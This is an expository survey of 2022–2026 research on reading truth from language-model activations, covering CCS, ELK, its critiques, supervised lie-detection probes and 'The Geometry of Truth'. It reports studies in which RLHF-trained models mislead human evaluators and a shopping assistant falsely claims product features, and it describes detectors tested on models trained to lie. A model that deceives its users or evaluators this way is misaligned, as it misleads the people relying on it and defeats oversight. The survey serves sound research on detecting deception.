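# Probing language models for truth in 2023: Contrast-Consistent Search, its critics and "The Geometry of Truth"

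## Contrast-Consistent Search and the problem it was meant to solve

Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) is a method for sorting statements into true and false using only the internal state of a language model, a neural network that learns to predict text. It needs no labeled examples. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, and during 2023 it became the starting point for a series of studies on whether researchers can read a model's latent knowledge separately from its output. Latent knowledge is information the model holds internally, whether or not its output states it.

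### The labelling problem

CCS responds to a worry about how developers train language models. A model first learns to imitate human text, including its misconceptions. Developers then usually apply reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the model to produce outputs that people rate highly, but raters can only reward what looks right to them. Neither stage rewards truth as such. Burns and colleagues argued that larger models probably would not help, because the fault lies in the training objective and not in the model's abilities.

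In 2022 this was largely an argument, and measurements came later. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues gave people three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage, or ten minutes to judge a computer program. After the model was trained with RLHF, people approved its programs 14.3 percentage points more often, though the share of correct programs barely changed. In one version of the reading task, people accepted 65.1% of wrong answers, up from 41.0% before RLHF.

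In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave a shopping assistant built on Llama-3-8b a table of product features, so it plainly had the information. When the table showed that a product lacked the feature the customer wanted, the assistant said the product had it in 11.8% of cases before RLHF and 67.9% after. The researchers also estimated the model's belief from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. They concluded that RLHF had left the belief mostly unchanged but had weakened the link between what the model believed and what it claimed.

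The obvious fix is to train on statements that people have labeled true or false, but this works only when people can check the statements. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a task on which pretrained models far outperform people, and on which prompting the models with labels from human annotators left part of their ability unused.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), of the Alignment Research Center, named the general problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK). Their example is the SmartVault, a building that guards a diamond using sensors and actuators. An AI system searches over sequences of actions, predicts what the camera would show for each sequence, and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences look good only because they swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. A model that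 predicts the video correctly in such a case must have represented the tampering somewhere in its computation. ELK is the problem of getting the model to report the tampering.

One could attach a second output to the model, a "reporter" that answers questions using the model's internal computation, and train it on scenes simple enough that people are sure of the answers. Christiano and colleagues described two reporters this training could produce. A direct translator maps the model's internal representation of events into human concepts, while a human simulator computes what a person would conclude from watching the video. Their answers are identical on the training scenes, so the data don't favour the translator. They differ when a theft is too clever for any human to notice, in which case the translator reports that the diamond is gone and the simulator reports that it is safe. If the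 human labellers make mistakes, the simulator fits the data better than the translator because it reproduces those mistakes.

Christiano and colleagues posed ELK as a worst-case problem. They dropped a training strategy as soon as they could describe a plausible situation in which it failed, because they feared that methods that worked on human-level systems might fail soon after systems passed that level, leaving little time to find others. One strategy they examined, which is similar to CCS, penalises a reporter for giving inconsistent answers on different inputs. Their counterexample was a reporter that learns to look consistent without being honest, though they called this argument "very far from watertight".

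Burns and colleagues studied an average-case, empirical version of the same problem. They asked how well a method does on typical questions with existing models, and they hoped to use consistency to solve the problem.

### Activations and linear probes

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers for each token, called its activations or hidden states. Each vector is a point in a high-dimensional space, so a short text such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" yields one point per layer and token. Researchers often use the point at the last token, because by then the model has processed the whole text.

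A linear probe is a simple classifier for such points. It takes a weighted sum of the activations φ, adds a constant b, and squeezes the result into a number between 0 and 1:

p = σ(θ·φ + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The weights θ define a direction in activation space, and the probe measures how far along that direction a point lies. Training a probe changes θ and b but not the language model.

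Logistic regression is the standard supervised way to find θ and b. Given the correct labels, it chooses the values that make those labels most probable. *LUMOS* (2026) is a recent example. It pairs each question with one correct and one incorrect answer, takes the last token's activations at each layer, fits a separate logistic regression for every layer, and keeps the layer that does best on a development set.

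Principal component analysis (PCA) uses no labels. It finds the direction along which a set of activations varies most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. The first component will line up with whatever causes the most variation, which may be truth or something else.

Supervised probes have found knowledge that does not appear in models' outputs. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, put about 1,700 factual questions to three open-weight models and trained a linear classifier on the hidden states. The classifier ranked correct answers above wrong ones more reliably than any score they computed from output probabilities alone. The relative gap averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for a Llama model to 57% for a Gemma model. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer first even though the model had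 not produced it in 1,000 attempts. Training the classifier required labelled answers, which people do not have for questions they cannot check.

### How CCS works

CCS uses a logical constraint in place of labels. "Yes" and "No" cannot both be correct answers to a clear-cut question, so their probabilities should add up to one. Burns and colleagues reasoned that few features in a model other than truth would behave this way. In 2023, critics challenged this premise by proving that arbitrary features can satisfy the same conditions.

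The method starts from contrast pairs. The researcher writes a question out twice, once with each answer, so that "Are cats mammals? Yes" is x⁺ and "Are cats mammals? No" is x⁻. Any two mutually exclusive answers will work, such as "positive" and "negative" for the sentiment of a film review. One half of each pair is true and the other false, and the researcher does not need to know which.

The model then processes both halves, and the researcher records the activations φ(x⁺) and φ(x⁻). These differ regardless of truth because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". A probe that detected only the last word could give every "Yes" text a probability of 1 and every "No" text a probability of 0, which would be consistent but would not indicate which texts were true. To remove this shortcut, Burns and colleagues normalised the two groups separately. They subtracted the mean μ⁺ of all the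 "Yes" vectors from each "Yes" vector, and the mean μ⁻ of all the "No" vectors from each "No" vector. The two groups then share a centre and no longer form separate clusters.

A linear probe turns the normalised activations into probabilities p(x⁺) and p(x⁻). Training adjusts θ and b to make the sum of two penalties, averaged over all pairs, as small as possible:

consistency loss = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

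confidence loss = min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities sum to one, so a probe could trivially minimize it on its own by giving 0.5 to everything. The confidence loss rules out this solution by penalizing the probe unless at least one of the two probabilities is near zero. The confidence loss on its own also has a trivial solution, which is to give zero to both halves of the pair.

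Suppose a probe gives p(x⁺) = 0.9 and p(x⁻) = 0.2. The consistency loss is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01, the confidence loss is 0.2² = 0.04, and the total is 0.05. A probe that gives 0.5 to both halves has a consistency loss of 0 and a confidence loss of 0.25, so training moves away from it. To answer, CCS averages the two estimates of the probability of "Yes", p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻). Here the average is (0.9 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.85, so the answer is "Yes".

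Swapping the numbers, so that p(x⁺) = 0.2 and p(x⁻) = 0.9, leaves the loss at 0.05 but changes the averaged prediction to 0.15 and the answer to "No". CCS can therefore split statements into two groups, but its loss doesn't determine which group is true and which is false.

Burns and colleagues proposed a way to identify the true and false groups without labels. Joining a statement from each group with "and" gives a false statement, because one of the two is false. The group that the joint statement falls into is therefore the false one. In their evaluations, for simplicity, they instead scored both possible labellings on the test set and reported the better one. This choice uses only one bit of information from the correct answers, but it raises the score expected from random guessing. On a test set of 400 questions, a probe that guessed at random would average about 52%, not 50%.

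### What Burns and colleagues found

The experiments covered six models and ten datasets, which included film and product reviews, news topics, story endings, textual entailment (whether one passage implies another), yes-no questions and everyday physical reasoning. The researchers turned every task into a choice between two answers, balanced so that each answer was correct equally often. They sampled 1,000 examples from each dataset except one, which had 500, and used about nine prompt wordings per dataset. They trained on 60% of the examples and tested on the rest. For each probe, they ran the optimisation ten times and kept the run with the lowest loss.

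They compared CCS with zero-shot prompting, in which the model is asked the question directly and the answer with the higher probability is taken. In the calibrated version, they shifted the threshold so that predictions split evenly between the two answers. Logistic regression trained on the correct labels served as a ceiling. The table gives percent accuracy, averaged over datasets and prompts.

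| Model | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 89.8 |
| Mean of these five | 67.2 | 71.2 | 83.7 |
| T0 | 90.5 | 77.6 | 90.5 |

T0 stands outside the means because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets, including some of the test examples.

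It was surprising that CCS beat guessing at all, since it uses neither labels nor the model's outputs. But most of its four-point lead over prompting comes from T5, and across the other four models the lead shrinks to just under two points. CCS also closes only about a quarter of the gap between calibrated prompting and the supervised ceiling. GPT-J is the only one of the six models with the purely left-to-right design of today's chatbots. CCS reached 61.7% accuracy on it, while logistic regression reached 78.1%, so CCS missed a good deal of usable information in the model.

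Further checks suggested that CCS was picking up something more general than the quirks of one dataset. A probe trained on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy on the other datasets, slightly better than probes trained and tested on the same dataset. CCS also depended less on the wording of the prompt. The standard deviation of its accuracy across prompts was 3.2 points, against 6.1 for calibrated prompting. Burns and colleagues also tried a simpler method, which applied PCA to the differences between the two halves of each pair and split the examples along the first component. It averaged 70.1%. They took this as a sign that truth is a prominent feature of activations, but it also suggested that the CCS loss may have been adding little, which re-tests in 2023 confirmed.

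The experiment closest to the original worry tried to separate a model's outputs from the information it represents internally. Burns and colleagues put questions with absurd answers before each prompt, such as one saying that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon, and expected the models to imitate the bad answers. This had little effect on most models, but UnifiedQA's calibrated zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. Those CCS figures come from activations in the encoder, the part of the network that reads the input. With activations from the decoder, which produces the output, CCS accuracy also fell, from 81.0% to 73.5%.

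A footnote in the paper weakens the apparent evidence that the model represents correct answers it doesn't output. A prefix with correct answers had much the same effect as the misleading one, so the drop may come from the prefix being unusual text. In that case, the test shows that CCS tolerates odd prompts but reveals little about suppressed knowledge. Burns and colleagues did find that the prefix made numbers more probable as outputs, matching the numerical answers it contained, and they read this as some evidence of real imitation. They did not test a case in which a model actively lied.

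### Burns's case for future models

In a companion post for alignment researchers, *How "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" Fits* (2022), Burns was more cautious about these results and more ambitious about where they might lead. Burns wrote that the paper did not show that existing models have beliefs in any very meaningful sense, that CCS can recover knowledge beyond the human level, that it can catch a model in active deception, or that anyone could tell a model's own belief apart from its representation of what a human would say. Burns guessed that current models might contain only representations of what a human would say.

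That gap is another form of ELK's human simulator problem. Truth is consistent under negation, but so is "what a human would say is true", and CCS has no built-in way to favor one over the other. Researchers call such features truth-like. Burns responded with a chain of hypotheses about a future, superhuman model.

- The model will consistently represent only a small number of truth-like features. Tracking whether a statement is true, or whether people would think so, helps to predict text. Tracking what Bill Gates would think of it rarely does, unless the prompt asks.
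- Researchers can find all of these features. They could run something like CCS once, then search again for a direction that also has a low loss but does not correlate with the first, and continue.
- One of the features will be whether the statement is actually true, by the model's own lights. Burns expected that one to three bits of information would then be enough to pick it out, and thought that even ten bits, or 1,024 candidates, would be manageable.
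- Researchers can supply those last bits without labels.

For the last step, Burns relayed a suggestion from Beth Barnes. On questions so hard that only a superhuman model could answer them, the "what a human would say" feature should be near 50/50, while the feature for the model's own belief should strongly favor one answer. This works only when people are aware that they don't know the answer. In the SmartVault example, someone watching the doctored video is sure that the diamond is safe, so a feature that tracks human opinion would favor one answer as strongly as a feature that tracks the truth. Burns also considered a model that represents what a misaligned AI system would say, but thought this case was harder and only sketched a solution.

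Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) partly tested the second hypothesis in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They combined several predictors trained without labels, hoping that at least one would follow the truth when some other feature was more prominent. The combination sometimes did better than existing methods, but not reliably.

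## How CCS was received and re-tested, March to July 2023

The CCS paper drew unusual enthusiasm from alignment researchers. In a long review posted in January 2024 in the comments under *How “Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision” Fits*, one commenter recalled that OpenAI's alignment team was very excited and that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, called the paper "Very Dignified Work!" The reviewer had expected the method to fail, and credited Burns and colleagues with bringing unsupervised knowledge discovery to a broader audience. But after a year of follow-up work, the reviewer judged the results somewhat overstated and plain CCS not particularly promising as a way to elicit knowledge. Another commenter replied more harshly that many people had dramatically overrated the results because they misunderstood what the researchers had done and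 why it worked. A further reply attributed the excitement partly to the ELK report still being new at the time.

### Roger's experiments

In March 2023, Roger reran CCS for *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, using UnifiedQA, a model trained for question answering, and GPT-J, a model trained only to predict the next token. Roger kept only datasets on which a supervised probe reached at least 90% accuracy, so the activations held the information that CCS was meant to find.

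In CCS's favor, a single probe trained on all the datasets together did about as well as a separate probe for each, so CCS had found something the datasets share.

Roger also measured the accuracy of untrained probes with random weights, which the original paper had not done. They averaged about 75% on some easy datasets. This is partly because the scoring keeps the better of the two labellings, so a probe that gets 25% of the answers right counts as 75% accurate. But this raises the score for pure guessing by only about two percentage points. For random probes to average 75%, many directions must already separate the true statements from the false ones.

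Burns agreed in the comments that random probes were the right baseline, but doubted that they would do so well on most models and datasets. Burns also noted that going from 75% to 95% accuracy still removes four-fifths of the errors.

Roger also tested Burns's hope that a model has only a few truth-like features, which one to three extra bits of information could tell apart. Roger ran CCS 20 times, constraining each new direction to be at right angles to all the earlier ones. Average accuracy fell only slightly, especially on UnifiedQA. Combinations of these directions were often good probes too. Including or excluding each of the 20 directions gives 2²⁰ candidates, so Roger concluded that picking out the model's beliefs would take at least 20 bits.

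Roger then deleted single directions from the activations. Removing the direction that CCS had found on UnifiedQA cut the accuracy of a new CCS probe only from 92% to 91%. Removing the direction that runs from the average false statement to the average true one cut it to chance, for CCS and supervised probes alike. All the information that a linear probe could use therefore lay along one direction, and CCS had not found it. (Computing that direction requires labels, so a user of CCS could not simply switch to it.)

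Burns read these results differently. Many planes can divide two well-separated clusters in a high-dimensional space, so the 20 probes might all sort statements in the same way and amount to a single feature. A toy case that Roger gave in the same discussion shows how this can happen. Put every true statement at the point (1, 1, …, 1) and every false one at (−1, −1, …, −1). Each coordinate separates the two groups perfectly, so n dimensions yield n perfect probes at right angles to one another. Scaling up any of these probes drives the CCS loss towards zero, so the loss does not favour one over another. If the first coordinate is deleted, the others still separate the groups, but deleting the direction (1, 1, …, 1), which joins the two clusters, moves every point to the origin and leaves nothing to classify. The toy case therefore reproduces both of Roger's findings, even though all n probes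 classify every statement identically.

So the number of orthogonal probes is weak evidence of the number of distinct features, and the estimate of 20 bits doesn't follow from it. But the toy case doesn't prove that the real probes give the same answers, because Roger measured their accuracy, not how often they agreed. Two probes that are 92% and 91% accurate can disagree on at most 17% of the test questions, whose answers people already know. That limit doesn't apply to other questions, so the probes could still disagree on a question that people get wrong, which is the case that matters for ELK.

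Two other findings were less open to reinterpretation. The first was that trained CCS probes sometimes had a higher loss on test questions than a probe that gives the same answer to everything. A probe that always answers p has a CCS loss of p² + (2p − 1)², which is lowest at p = 0.4, where it equals 0.2. The trained probes that did worse than this had overfitted, and often confidently rated both halves of a pair as true or both as false. Their answers could still be right, because CCS averages the two halves, and the better-judged half can determine the result. Burns replied that accuracy matters more than loss, and that an unsupervised method can always include the target questions in its training data. That is a fair defence of CCS as a way of sorting a given set of questions, but it weakens the claim that the probe has found a feature that behaves consistently, as truth does.

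Roger also found that CCS results on GPT-J depended on the last words of the input. When he added a remark such as "That's right!" after the answer, CCS accuracy at the last layer sometimes dropped sharply, while logistic regression was unaffected. Activations from eight layers earlier gave better results. Roger tentatively suggested that the last layer of a left-to-right model keeps mainly what helps to predict the next token. UnifiedQA's encoder did not have this weakness. In *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, presented at an ICML 2023 workshop, Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang reported improving CCS on left-to-right models. They also used statements joined by "and" to decide which group was the true one, as Burns and colleagues had proposed but not done.

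### How much the loss function contributes

In May 2023 the machine-learning researcher Scott Emmons argued that most of CCS's performance came from the contrast pairs rather than the new loss function. The January 2024 review endorsed this view. Emmons drew on results in the original paper, where Burns and colleagues had tried PCA on the pair differences and also a search for a direction along which the differences form two clusters. He quoted average accuracies of 69.2% for PCA and 69.8% for the search. The current version of the paper gives 70.1% for PCA, 70.2% for the search and 71.2% for CCS. The first two figures match the averages of the paper's results for individual models. On T0, which the averages leave out, PCA trailed CCS by 12 points, but the search slightly beat CCS.

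The near-tie has a mathematical explanation. Choose a direction, and let X be the score of the "Yes" half of a pair along it and Y the score of the "No" half. Normalisation centres both groups, so E[X] = E[Y] = 0. The variance of the difference is then

Var(X − Y) = E[(X − Y)²] = E[X²] + E[Y²] − 2E[XY]

PCA on the differences finds the direction that makes this quantity largest. The first two terms reflect confidence, since they grow as scores move away from zero. The third reflects consistency, since it grows when the two halves have scores of opposite sign. A pair with scores of 1 and −1 contributes 4 to the average, a pair with 0.1 and −0.1 contributes 0.04, and a pair that scores 1 on both halves contributes nothing. PCA therefore favors both properties that Burns and colleagues wrote into their loss.

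Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, extended this analysis and found results that complicate Emmons's conclusion. They trained CCS probes on Llama-2-7b from 30 random starting points and removed one term of the loss at a time. On five datasets where CCS was reliable, the full loss gave 87–100% accuracy, the confidence term alone gave 81–100%, and the consistency term alone gave only 60–70%. When they used other methods to keep the probe from outputting 0.5 for every input, the consistency term alone still gave 58–77%, so the confidence term must do more than prevent that output.

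They found that it pulls the probe towards directions along which the activations vary a lot. Without it, a probe can easily achieve consistency by choosing a direction along which the activations vary little, so that every statement scores close to zero. Schouten and Bloem concluded that the sum of the two halves' scores should vary little *relative to* the scores themselves.

PCA was more fragile than CCS because the direction of highest variance does not always track truth. When Schouten and Bloem took activations at the full stop instead of the answer word, PCA on the differences fell to 51–56% on three of nine datasets, while CCS stayed above 90%. On those three datasets, truth lay along the second or fourth component instead of the first. Their method drops the first two terms of the variance formula and keeps only −2E[XY], which is large only when the scores are both sizeable and opposite.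 It scored 93–99% on the same datasets and, unlike CCS, needs no random starting point. So Emmons was right that contrast pairs make the search easy in the usual setting, but a consistency requirement still helps when something other than truth varies more.

Changing the loss cannot fix badly constructed contrast pairs. On COPA, a dataset about causes and effects, CCS stayed near chance. The most contrast-consistent direction separated unpleasant endings (dinner guests "went hungry") from pleasant ones (guests "were gracious"). The second direction predicted the correct answers with 70% accuracy.

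### Supervised probes and the word "not"

Unlike CCS, *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It’s Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023), first posted in April 2023, used statements labelled true or false to train its probe. Azaria and Mitchell reasoned that a model needs some notion of truth to predict what comes next, since a text that says "The sun orbits the Earth" may well go on to call this a misconception. They assembled 6,084 true and false statements on six topics: cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. They made most of these from tables, creating false statements by swapping in a value from another row. They trained a small neural network, with three hidden layers, on a language model's activations for five topics and tested it on the sixth.

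The classifier's accuracy at the best layer averaged 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for Llama-2-7b. Showing OPT a few labelled examples and asking it directly gave about 54%. On 245 sentences that OPT had written, the classifier's accuracy was lower, reaching 64% at the best layer. It labelled about 70% of these sentences as true although fewer than half were, and Azaria and Mitchell suspected that it was labelling anything plausible as true. Using some of the sentences to set a stricter threshold raised accuracy on the rest to 71%.

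Testing on a new topic guards against a classifier that has only learned facts about cities, but not against one that relies on the form of the sentences. Nearly all of these statements were affirmative. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt the probes on LLaMA 30b, using three late layers and keeping the best of ten probes each time, and got similarly good results on new topics. They then tested whether the probes could handle a change in form by inserting "not" into statements about scientific facts and companies, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table gives percent accuracy across the three layers.

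| Topic | Affirmative statements | Negated, after training on other affirmative topics | Negated, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81.0–82.6 | 37.3–40.8 | 52.6–60.1 |
| Companies | 72.2–76.6 | 43.1–55.5 | 56.7–62.9 |

For the last column, they trained the probes on the affirmative versions of the test statements and on labelled negations from the other topic. Even then, accuracy was only a little above chance.

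Five of the six results in the middle column are below chance (50%). A probe that ignored "not" would score roughly 18% on the negated facts, because it would misjudge the negation of every fact it had classified correctly. The scores of 37–41% suggest that the probes partly tracked whether the underlying claim was true, regardless of the negation.

Later work supports this reading. Schouten and Bloem found separate directions in Llama-2 for whether a statement is true and for whether it would be true without its "not". The two always agree on affirmative statements, so a probe trained only on those can learn a mixture of both, which fails on negated statements, where the two differ. They were replicating *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024), whose classifier distinguished simple true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy. The failure that Levinstein and Herrmann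 found therefore came from those probes and their training data, and does not prove that models lack a more general representation of truth.

Their broader objection to supervised probes, which doesn't depend on negation, is that people can label only statements whose truth they are sure of. On such statements, many other properties coincide with truth, such as being commonly believed, appearing in textbooks or being accepted by scientists. More varied data can rule out some of these properties, but separating truth from what people accept would require correct labels for the statements people get wrong. Mistakes in the labels would favour a probe for common belief, just as they favour ELK's human simulator.

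Even an accurate probe may not show what a model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann compare the probe to someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts rest entirely on the uncle's advice, but they aren't his beliefs, because he doesn't act on them. On this view, a representation counts as a belief only if the model also uses it.

### Consistency without truth

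Levinstein and Herrmann also tested CCS on pairs made from a plain sentence and its negation. The probes had very low losses, between 0.003 and 0.013, but were only 50–57% accurate. At two of the three layers, they gave the plain sentences an average probability of at least 0.97 and the negated ones at most 0.04. They had learned to detect the negation, which normalisation was supposed to prevent.

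The probes behind these figures had a hidden layer of 100 units, whereas Burns and colleagues mainly used linear ones. Subtracting each group's mean gives both groups the same average score along any direction, which makes this shortcut hard for a linear probe to use, but a probe with a hidden layer can exploit other differences between the groups. Levinstein and Herrmann wrote that the other versions they tried behaved similarly. The result clearly shows that a low loss is no evidence of accuracy, but is weaker evidence about how often linear CCS fails this way.

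They then argued that the problem lies in the principle behind CCS. For any proposition A, Pr(A) + Pr(not A) = 1. This holds when A is "x", but also when A is "x is true and commonly believed", whose negation is "x is false or not commonly believed". Requiring a probe to obey all the other laws of probability would rule out some alternatives to truth, but not all of them.

The example is weaker than it seems because CCS applies the same probe to both halves of a pair. If x is true but obscure, neither x nor its negation is both true and commonly believed. A probe for that property would give both a low score, and the consistency loss would penalise it. To avoid the penalty, the probe would have to distinguish plain sentences from negated ones and apply a different rule to each. Their experiment suggests that probes sometimes can. A probe for "most people believe x" could use a single rule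 on questions where opinion is settled, since nearly everyone who accepts a statement rejects its negation. The general conclusion therefore still holds, and Farquhar and colleagues formally proved a version of it in December 2023.

The probe's outputs also don't measure how sure the model is. A pair of probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 is perfectly consistent but has a confidence loss of 0.16. Moving them to 0.99 and 0.01 cuts the loss to 0.0001, regardless of how sure the model is.

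Tests in 2026 support the worry that probes follow something close to truth rather than truth itself. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, had three models play characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist, and collected 8,916 responses. Many of the eight existing probes they tested failed to flag the falsehoods reliably, particularly when comparing correct and incorrect answers given under the same persona. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found that detectors improved with model capability when a prompt told the model to lie. On 13 models trained to lie, whose hidden beliefs Cooney had checked in their written reasoning, every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse. Only a judge that read the reasoning still did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but it had an advantage because Cooney had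 selected for beliefs that appeared in the reasoning.

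## Marks and Tegmark: is truth a direction in activation space?

Levinstein and Herrmann showed that accurate probes could fail on statements containing the word "not". In response, Marks and Tegmark (2023) built cleaner data for *The Geometry of Truth*. They used it to test whether a model has a truth direction, a direction in activation space that separates true from false statements regardless of topic or grammar.

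The October 2023 version of their paper studied LLaMA-13B. An August 2024 revision repeated the work on LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and many of the numbers changed.

### Separating truth from likelihood

The main datasets contain short statements that a model of this size probably understands: 1,496 about which country a city is in, 354 about the meaning of Spanish words, 1,980 of the form "x is larger than y" and 1,980 of the form "x is smaller than y". Marks and Tegmark tried to remove wording that hinted at whether a statement was true. For instance, when they made a false statement about a city, they chose the wrong country at random, with probability proportional to how often it appeared in the true statements, so that a sentence ending in "China" was no more likely to be true than any other.

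They then built harder sets from the simple ones. They negated the city and Spanish statements by inserting "not", and made compound statements by joining two city statements with "and" or "or". In the "and" set, each half is independently true with probability 1/√2, or about 71%, so the whole statement is true half the time.

The negations matter because a probe that seems to detect truth may be detecting likely text. Language models are trained mainly to predict text, and true statements are often more predictable than false ones. In the 2024 revision, the correlation between a statement's truth and the log probability the model gave it was r = 0.85 for city statements and −0.63 for their negated versions. "Paris is not in France" is false but contains a familiar pairing, while "Paris is not in Japan" is true but an odd thing to write. A probe for likelihood would therefore do well on the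 original statements and worse than chance on the negated ones.

As a further check, Marks and Tegmark made a dataset called "likely", which is unrelated to factual truth. It consists of 10,000 passages generated by the model, each ending in either the most probable next token or the 100th most probable. A probe trained on it learns only how likely the text is.

### Where the information sits and how it is arranged

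The revision first used activation patching to find which activations affect whether the model treats a statement as true. The researcher runs the model on a true statement and on a false one that differs by a word. They then copy activations from the true run into the false run, one position at a time, and check whether the model is now more likely to call the false statement true. In the 7B and 13B models, activations over the closing full stop carried information about the whole statement. In the 70B model, this held for the city statements but not for the Spanish ones.

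Marks and Tegmark then recorded the activations over the full stop and applied PCA. In LLaMA-13B, true and false statements formed visibly separate groups along the top two components of each main dataset. After they removed the top few components, a linear probe could barely separate true statements from false ones using what remained.

The plots depend partly on the uniformity of the data. Marks and Tegmark restricted the number comparisons to values between fifty-one and ninety-nine because the size of the numbers would have dominated the top components if the range were wider. In a less uniform dataset about companies, the statements fell into three clusters, one for each sentence template.

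The groups also did not always separate along the same axis. In LLaMA-13B, the axis for city statements was at right angles to the axis for their negations, and the axes for "larger than" and "smaller than" pointed in opposite directions. Marks and Tegmark considered three explanations. The model might have no truth direction, only features such as "this city goes with this country". It might have a separate truth direction for each type of statement. Or it might have one truth direction alongside other features that correlate positively with truth in some datasets and negatively in others. They favored the last.

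A small model shows how it would work. Give each statement two coordinates, (k·a, t). Here t is 1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false, a is 1 if the city and country belong together and −1 if they don't, and k is the strength of the association feature. In affirmative statements a = t, so the axis from false to true points along (k, 1). In negated statements a = −t, and the axis points along (−k, 1). The cosine of the angle between them is

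cos = (1 − k²) / (1 + k²)

With k = 3 the cosine is −0.8, so the axes are nearly opposite. With k = 1 it is 0, a right angle, and with k = 1/3 it is 0.8, so the axes nearly coincide. According to the revision, the city axes in LLaMA-2-13B follow the same progression, starting out opposite in early layers, rotating to a right angle and eventually lining up. That fits an association feature that is strong at first and then becomes weaker than the truth feature.

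Under this model, training a probe on both the statements and their negations should remedy the problem. The association coordinate then averages to zero among the true statements and among the false ones, so only the truth coordinate separates them.

### Transfer to new kinds of statement

The second line of evidence was that probes trained on one kind of statement often worked on others. In the 2023 version, every method Marks and Tegmark tried reached at least 95% accuracy on Spanish translation after training only on number comparisons. After training on cities and their negations, average accuracy across the datasets was 73% for logistic regression, 84% for CCS and 86% for a new method, the mass-mean probe. CCS beat logistic regression without labels, though its contrast pairs came from data in which truth stood out unusually well. Probes trained on the "likely" dataset generally did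 poorly, especially on the negated sets.

*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) tests whether wording alone could explain the transfer. Garg trained classifiers on the words and letter sequences of the same statements, without using a language model, and compared their accuracy with the mass-mean results in the revision. The table gives percent accuracy.

| Trained on | Tested on | Wording only | LLaMA-2-13B | LLaMA-2-70B |
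|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish words | 49 | 97 | 97 |
| Cities and their negations | Negated Spanish words | 50 | 96 | 99 |
| Cities | Negated cities | 35 | 75 | 37 |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0 | 7 | 55 |

The top two rows are strong evidence that the probes detect something about meaning, because nothing in the wording of a number comparison helps classify statements about Spanish. The bottom two rows show the effect of leaving opposites out of the training data. Wording alone is enough to classify "larger than" statements with 99% accuracy, because a high first number and a low second one nearly determine whether the statement is true. The same rule gets every "smaller than" statement wrong. The 13B probe's 7% accuracy suggests it learned something similar. Marks and Tegmark found that transfer generally improved with model size, but it got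 worse for the city probe trained without negations.

### Mass-mean probing

A mass-mean probe takes the average activation of the true statements, μ⁺, and of the false ones, μ⁻, and uses the direction between them:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

Computing θ involves no optimisation. Deleting θ left Roger's probes at chance, and the revision quotes a theorem by Belrose and colleagues that explains why. The deletion makes the means of the two classes equal, and when the means are equal, no linear classifier trained with a standard loss can do better than giving every input the same answer.

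Marks and Tegmark introduced mass-mean probing because logistic regression can separate the classes perfectly and still find the wrong direction. For example, suppose two true statements lie at (1.5, 1) and (0.5, −1), and two false ones at (−0.5, 1) and (−1.5, −1). The true mean is (1, 0) and the false mean is (−1, 0), so the mass-mean direction is (1, 0).

On separable data like these, logistic regression converges to the maximum-margin separator, the line farthest from the nearest points on either side. Here that line is perpendicular to (2, −1). Along (2, −1) both true points score 2 and both false points score −2, so every point is 2/√5 ≈ 0.89 from the line. Along (1, 0) the scores are 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5, so the nearest points are only 0.5 from the line perpendicular to (1, 0). Both probes classify all four points correctly, but the (2, −1) probe has the wider margin.

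Each point is the sum of two features. Truth contributes (1, 0) or (−1, 0), and an irrelevant feature, such as the length of the city's name, contributes (0.5, 1) or (−0.5, −1). The direction found by logistic regression, (2, −1), is at right angles to the irrelevant feature and so cancels its effect, but it differs from (1, 0), the direction in which truth moves the activations.

The difference matters when someone tries to change an activation. Adding (2, 0) to the false point (−1.5, −1) gives (0.5, −1), the true point with the same irrelevant feature. Moving along the logistic-regression direction to produce the same average change in score means adding (1.6, −0.8), which gives (0.1, −1.8). That point has the right truth value, but its irrelevant feature, −1.8, is outside the range of the data.

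The wider margin helps when classifying new statements of the same kind, and Marks and Tegmark recover it by multiplying θ by the inverse of the within-class covariance. They prove that the result matches the logistic-regression direction when both classes are Gaussian with equal covariance. They use θ itself for new kinds of statement and for interventions.

### Changing the model's verdict

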